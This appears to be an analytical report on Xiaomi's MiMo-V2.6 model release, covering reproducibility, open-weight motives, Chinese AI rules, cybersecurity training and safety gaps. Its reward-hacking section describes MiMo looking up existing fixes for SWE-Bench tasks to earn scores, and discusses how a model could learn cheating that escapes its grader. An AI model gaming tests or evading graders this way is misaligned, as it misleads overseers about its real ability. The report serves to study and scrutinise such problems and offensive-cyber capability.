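RL improved the scores on all 11 tests that the report lists. Four of those tests are Xiaomi's own and use the same kinds of task as the training sets, so the gains on the public tests are better evidence that the released tasks are useful for training. The coding scores in the last column come from one RL run and the other three from another, so no single model achieved them all.

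Outside researchers can repeat these experiments, or change one part of the method and compare their results with Xiaomi's, because the distilled model, the tasks and the framework are all available. They could not recreate the distilled model from Qwen, however, because the release does not include the training material that MiMo generated.

Outsiders cannot reproduce V2.6-Pro itself either, because they lack the pre-training data and most of the RL tasks. The main run used 1,568 tasks in each of 30 steps, or about 47,000 if none repeated, which is nearly seven times as many as Xiaomi released. Some of the coding tasks came from Xiaomi employees' requests and some from commercial data vendors, so Xiaomi may not be free to publish them all. The earlier version of V2.6 that graded the office tasks is not available for download either.

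The starting point for RL is also missing. At launch, the Hugging Face page *MiMo-V2.6* offered only the post-RL versions of the two large models. The V2.5 base models may be a fair substitute, since they have the same dimensions as the V2.6 models and used similar amounts of pre-training data. Xiaomi pre-trained both smaller models on 48 trillion tokens, V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion, and V2.6-Pro on 27 trillion of text plus 3 trillion of mixed material. These similarities suggest that Xiaomi built V2.6 on the earlier models. But outsiders would still have to do their own mid-training on agent data, and then find thousands of GPUs for the RL run.

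### Why Xiaomi gives models away

Xiaomi says it publishes its models to help researchers and other developers. It hoped MiMo-7B would help others build reasoning models that "benefit the larger community". With V2.5, it wrote that publishing weights mattered less than building an "ecosystem" with other developers. With V2.6, it wanted to give researchers a common baseline for comparing RL methods.

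Luo Fuli led the open-sourcing of V2.5, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. During the V2.6 livestream, Luo discussed science rather than openness, saying the team had spent nearly six months studying how far RL could scale.

Xiaomi has also been frank about wanting more developers to use MiMo. In March it offered a free week of V2-Pro through five agent and coding tools. When it released V2.5's weights, it promised to give away 100 trillion tokens of use within 30 days, in packages worth up to 659 yuan (about $95) per person. Presumably the free weights serve the same purpose, and Xiaomi expects some of these developers to become paying customers. By late August, V2.5 was processing about 9.9 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, the third-highest figure for any model, according to Amplifying's *mimo code*. It is hard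 to tell how much of that use is due to the open weights, since Hunter Alpha had topped OpenRouter's daily chart with closed weights.

Low prices probably matter at least as much. In October, V2.6-Pro cost $0.435 per million input tokens outside China, less than half of V2-Pro's lowest rate, and $0.87 per million output tokens, less than a third. Open weights add to the pressure on prices, because any hosting company can offer the same model for less. Xiaomi earns its money from devices, so it can tolerate this more easily than a specialist laboratory can. Open weights also bring in users a Chinese online service could not reach, such as foreign companies that will not send their data to Xiaomi but are willing to run MiMo on their own machines. Xiaomi does not give either of these as a reason.

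Supporting Chinese chips is at least partly a stated aim. Xiaomi worked with chipmakers on the code needed to run V2.5-Pro, and on the day of release the model ran on processors from five Chinese suppliers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlun, as well as on chips from Amazon and AMD. Xiaomi presents this as a contribution to the developer ecosystem. It probably also wants to depend less on Nvidia, whose most advanced chips are subject to US export controls. Open weights let every chipmaker do part of the work of supporting the model at its own expense.

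## Safety work, missing safety tests and Chinese rules

China regulates public AI services rather than AI models as such. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government bodies issued jointly. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets developers' software use a model. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

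### Before a public launch

Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A general-purpose public chatbot almost certainly meets that description. The article sets no tests, so the details come from technical standards. The first, TC260-003, appeared on March 4, 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on November 1, 2025. It is recommended rather than binding, but providers have good reason to follow it because it was written partly to support the filing process.

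A provider that follows it first samples each source of training data and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that runs from incitement against the state to discrimination and copyright infringement. It then filters the collected data. Human checkers review at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be acceptable.

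The provider also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates them every month. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks, so a model can pass with 200 rule-breaking answers in a sample of 2,000. The threshold applies to the model's raw output, however, and the provider must also screen what users type.

Another set of questions tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 500 of them and answer at least 500 others, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The questions it must answer prevent a provider from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive subject.

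After the launch, the Interim Measures require the provider to stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. Inspectors can also ask where the training data came from and how the provider labelled it. Chinese officials can therefore demand information about MiMo's data that Xiaomi has not published.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, thinks it is unclear whether the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The standard also covers a narrow range of risks. None of its 31 categories explicitly includes helping with cyberattacks, and nearly all of them concern what a model writes. A phone agent such as Xiaomi's miclaw could answer every test question acceptably and still delete the wrong files. DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud company and the phone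 maker Oppo helped draft the standard, but Xiaomi did not.

### Labels on generated content

Since September 1, 2025, providers have also had to follow the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which require two kinds of label. Explicit labels are ones people can see or hear, such as a notice beside a chatbot's answer or a spoken announcement in a recording. Implicit labels are stored in the file and include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage digital watermarks but do not require them.

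If a user asks for a copy without the explicit label, the provider may supply it as long as its terms make the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Providers must also include material about their labels when they file an algorithm or carry out a security assessment.

Fake videos that realistically imitated Lei Jun's voice, some with vulgar insults, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. At the 2025 session of China's parliament, Lei called the abuse of face-swapping and voice imitation a major area of illegal infringement. Xiaomi now sells a voice-cloning model that runs only on its own servers, so the company can label every recording.

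### Xiaomi's filings and the open weights

Xiaomi announced MiLM's filing on its official Weibo account on May 16, 2024, Pandaily reported. TC260-003 had appeared ten weeks earlier, so part of the security assessment may have predated the standard. Pandaily's report includes no results from the assessment.

A web search for a MiMo filing finds only the one for MiLM. This is weak evidence that Xiaomi hasn't filed for MiMo, because it could have filed without publicising it. The place to check is the regulators' lists. The Interim Measures do seem to cover MiMo, because they apply to models offered through a public website or an API, and Xiaomi offers MiMo through both.

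The Interim Measures do not mention published weights, and posting files for download does not clearly count as a service that generates content for the public. The most natural reading is that Xiaomi can release weights without a filing, but a company that uses them to run a public chatbot in mainland China becomes a provider with its own duties. Someone who runs MiMo privately, or offers it only to users abroad, falls outside the rules.

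Under the 2025 standard, providers of models that run on a phone should include a safety module on the device. The module checks output against a list of keywords, keeps logs and updates itself when the phone goes online. Xiaomi can build this into its own phones, as it would need to for the small MiMo model on the 18 Fold. The weights that anyone can download do not include one.

### Reward hacking

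Xiaomi's most detailed published safety work is about *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the environment or the grading instead of doing the task. Xiaomi first described the problem in an appendix to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. In SWE-Bench, models have to repair old versions of real programs. The official test environments still contained later versions of some programs, including the correct repairs, so a model could look up the answer in the program's history.

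The team measured this behaviour in an experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by counting commands that a model would use to search the history. It then switched to corrected environments for testing and cleaned its own training environments in the same way. Xiaomi says it repeatedly confirmed that its model showed no reward hacking at all, but the appendix gives no figures for MiMo. Counting known commands also can't detect cheating methods that nobody has thought of.

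*MiMo-V2.6* is more candid and reports that MiMo tended towards reward hacking in early experiments. It describes cases from five well-known open-source projects. In one, MiMo had to fix a bug in the charting library Matplotlib. It downloaded the latest version, which already contained the fix, and read the relevant file. In another, it looked up the history of the original bug report for the web framework Django.

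A human programmer might also reasonably check whether someone has already fixed a bug. But rewarding this in training teaches the model to find existing answers, which is of little use when a customer has a new problem. The scores also overstate the model's ability to repair software.

The team's first defence came before RL. The team collected cases of cheating and had MiMo examine its own faulty reasoning, rewrite that step and carry on with the task properly. The team added these examples, which show both the original mistake and the correction, to mid-training. It found that they improved the model's behaviour, but does not say by how much.

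It then cleared the environments of build logs, leftover repairs, compiled files and stored copies that could give away a solution, and removed every later change from each program's history. It also blocked network access to published fixes and told the model not to look for existing solutions.

Next, the team used another AI agent to search the cleaned environments for remaining ways to cheat. This "hack agent" started from known methods and also looked for new ones, finding many that the team had never seen during training. The team closed these gaps and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated the process until the agent could not cheat in any environment. This is the most convincing part of the work, because the agent's early successes showed that ordinary cleaning was not enough. However, its final failure shows only that this particular agent could find no more ways to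 cheat.

During training, the team regularly audited records of MiMo's rollouts, because a learning model may discover tricks that the hack agent did not. The AI grader that compares coding solutions also gave zero reward to any rollout it confirmed had used a leaked or outside answer.

This last step changes what the model learns. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts pass, and 2 of the 8 copied their answer. Without the correction, the average reward is 0.5 and all eight passes have an advantage of +0.5, so training encourages copying as much as honest work. If the grader catches both copies, the average falls to 6/16, or 0.375. The copies then have an advantage of −0.375, and the honest passes have +0.625.

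If the grader misses the copies, training rewards them. It may reward them more than honest solutions, because the grader also ranks code quality, and the project's own repair is likely to be neat and match the surrounding code. The report describes the zero-reward rule only for tasks that use this ranking, not for the coding tasks that MiMo usually passes, which are graded differently.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of rollouts throughout the final runs of both models. If that share refers to all rollouts, there could have been up to about 500 confirmed cases in each step of 25,000 rollouts. The figure includes only cheating that the grader detected and could prove, so if the grader caught only half of the cheating, the true share could be nearly 4 percent.

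Training penalises cheating only when the grader recognises it and rewards the rest, so over time the model could learn to cheat in less obvious ways. A low and steady figure could therefore mean either that the defences work or that the model has become better at escaping notice. Xiaomi could help to settle this by planting known cheats among the rollouts and publishing the share that the grader finds.

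A model can also earn an undeserved reward without cheating if a badly written test accepts a wrong answer. To find such tests, the team had a coding agent attempt each programming task four times and a second agent judge the solutions independently. The team reviewed any task where the test result did not match the second agent's judgment. For office tasks, it wrote fake solutions that looked correct without doing the work, and checked that the grader rejected them. It also added checks for unwanted changes to unrelated files and databases, which are a danger when agents work in a company's systems.

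### Training in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity made up 4 percent of the RL tasks for V2.6, or about 63 of the 1,568 tasks in each step. MiMo received a program with a known security flaw and had to produce an input that triggered it. The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically looks for faults in open-source software. A fixed rule checked whether MiMo had triggered the right flaw.

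*MiMo-V2.6* reports large improvements. CyberGym and SEC Bench Pro test whether a model can reproduce known flaws, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. MiMo Cyber Bench is Xiaomi's own test. A dash means the report gives no score.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – | – |
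| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | – | 79.1 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

The CyberGym scores are the most striking but need the most caution. Xiaomi corrected what it considered faults in the test, so its results are not comparable with other companies' published scores. CyberGym also draws on OSS-Fuzz and sets nearly the same kind of task as MiMo practised in training. V2.5-Pro's zero on Xiaomi's own test is odd, given that it scored 40 on CyberGym, and may have a technical cause.

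The attack tests are a better guide to the danger. Flash does slightly better than Pro on CyberGym but scores only 6.0 on ExploitGym, so a model that can trigger a flaw can't necessarily exploit it. Pro is clearly behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both attack tests, although its ExploitBench score is almost three times that of V2.5-Pro. It is uncertain how much of this gain came from the cybersecurity tasks, because V2.6 also became much better at programming in general.

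Xiaomi has released about 1,000 tasks of this kind and the small model that it trained on MiMo's output. That training raised the model's score on a reduced version of MiMo Cyber Bench from 5.7 to 31.3, and RL on the released tasks then raised it to 47.0. Anyone with fairly modest hardware can therefore start from a model that already has some of these skills and train it further.

All this has good defensive uses. A program's maintainer has to reproduce a reported flaw before repairing it, then check that the repair works. Many open-source projects have few volunteers and little money, so a cheap model that does this well would help them. The flaws used in training were also already on record, and a company with hundreds of millions of devices in people's homes has its own reasons to want better security tools.

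But attackers start with the same step, which Xiaomi calls a "foundational offensive-security skill" that underlies the development of attacks. Known flaws remain useful to criminals because many people are slow to install updates, and a cheap model makes it practical to try many of these flaws. Xiaomi can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts on its own service, but not when someone runs the downloaded weights. A skilled user can also train away a model's refusals.

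The most capable attackers gain less from MiMo if they can get past the safeguards on stronger closed models. For less capable attackers, a model that is cheap, fairly good and free of supervision may matter more than one with the best score. There is a reasonable case for releasing V2.6, but Xiaomi does not make it in its report, which treats cybersecurity as another area to improve and does not discuss who might misuse the result.

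### Self-improvement and missing safety results

The introduction to Xiaomi's report, *MiMo-V2.6: Scaling Reinforcement Learning Towards Self-Improvement*, presents the V2.6 training run as a practical step towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which models keep extending their own abilities through exploration and feedback. Xiaomi hopes the tools it released will help other researchers pursue the same aim.

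AI already does much of the work of training these models. Agents write many of the training tasks and check them for leaks, and an earlier version of V2.6 grades the office tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a possible cycle in which a model learns from specialist teacher models, becomes a better teacher through more RL, and then trains the next model. Xiaomi's staff still design the training and repair it when it crashes, so the models are still some way from improving themselves unaided.

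The quality of models' judgement matters more as they take over more of the work. A model that grades another from the same family may miss the errors they share, and the next model can then learn those errors as correct. Xiaomi partly addresses this by comparing different models' verdicts when it writes the grading criteria, but a single MiMo model does the grading during RL. The report describes no limit on self-improvement and no ability that would lead Xiaomi to delay a release, and it has no section on misuse, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

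Xiaomi gives its models ordinary safety training. For V2-Flash, one of the specialist teacher models covered safety, and another language model scored answers against detailed criteria and reference answers. But none of the 12 tests that compare the finished model with its teachers measures safety. This gap matters because the same comparison shows that the model lost some of its teachers' ability in web search and creative writing, and it could have lost some of their caution too.

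The V2.5-Pro model card again mentions a safety teacher without giving any safety results. It also contains no advice on unsuitable uses. The V2.6 report has even less on safety, which is not among the subjects of the main RL run or the examples of skills that the team added afterwards. In the report, "alignment" in MiMo's behaviour means not cheating on programming tasks.

Xiaomi may well have unpublished safety results. If it followed the national standard for its public chatbot, it has tested MiMo on at least 1,000 questions about refusals and 2,000 about harmful content, and could easily publish the scores. These tests would not cover cyberattacks or the behaviour of agents. Outside researchers can test for those without Xiaomi's permission by downloading the weights and running the model on their own computers.
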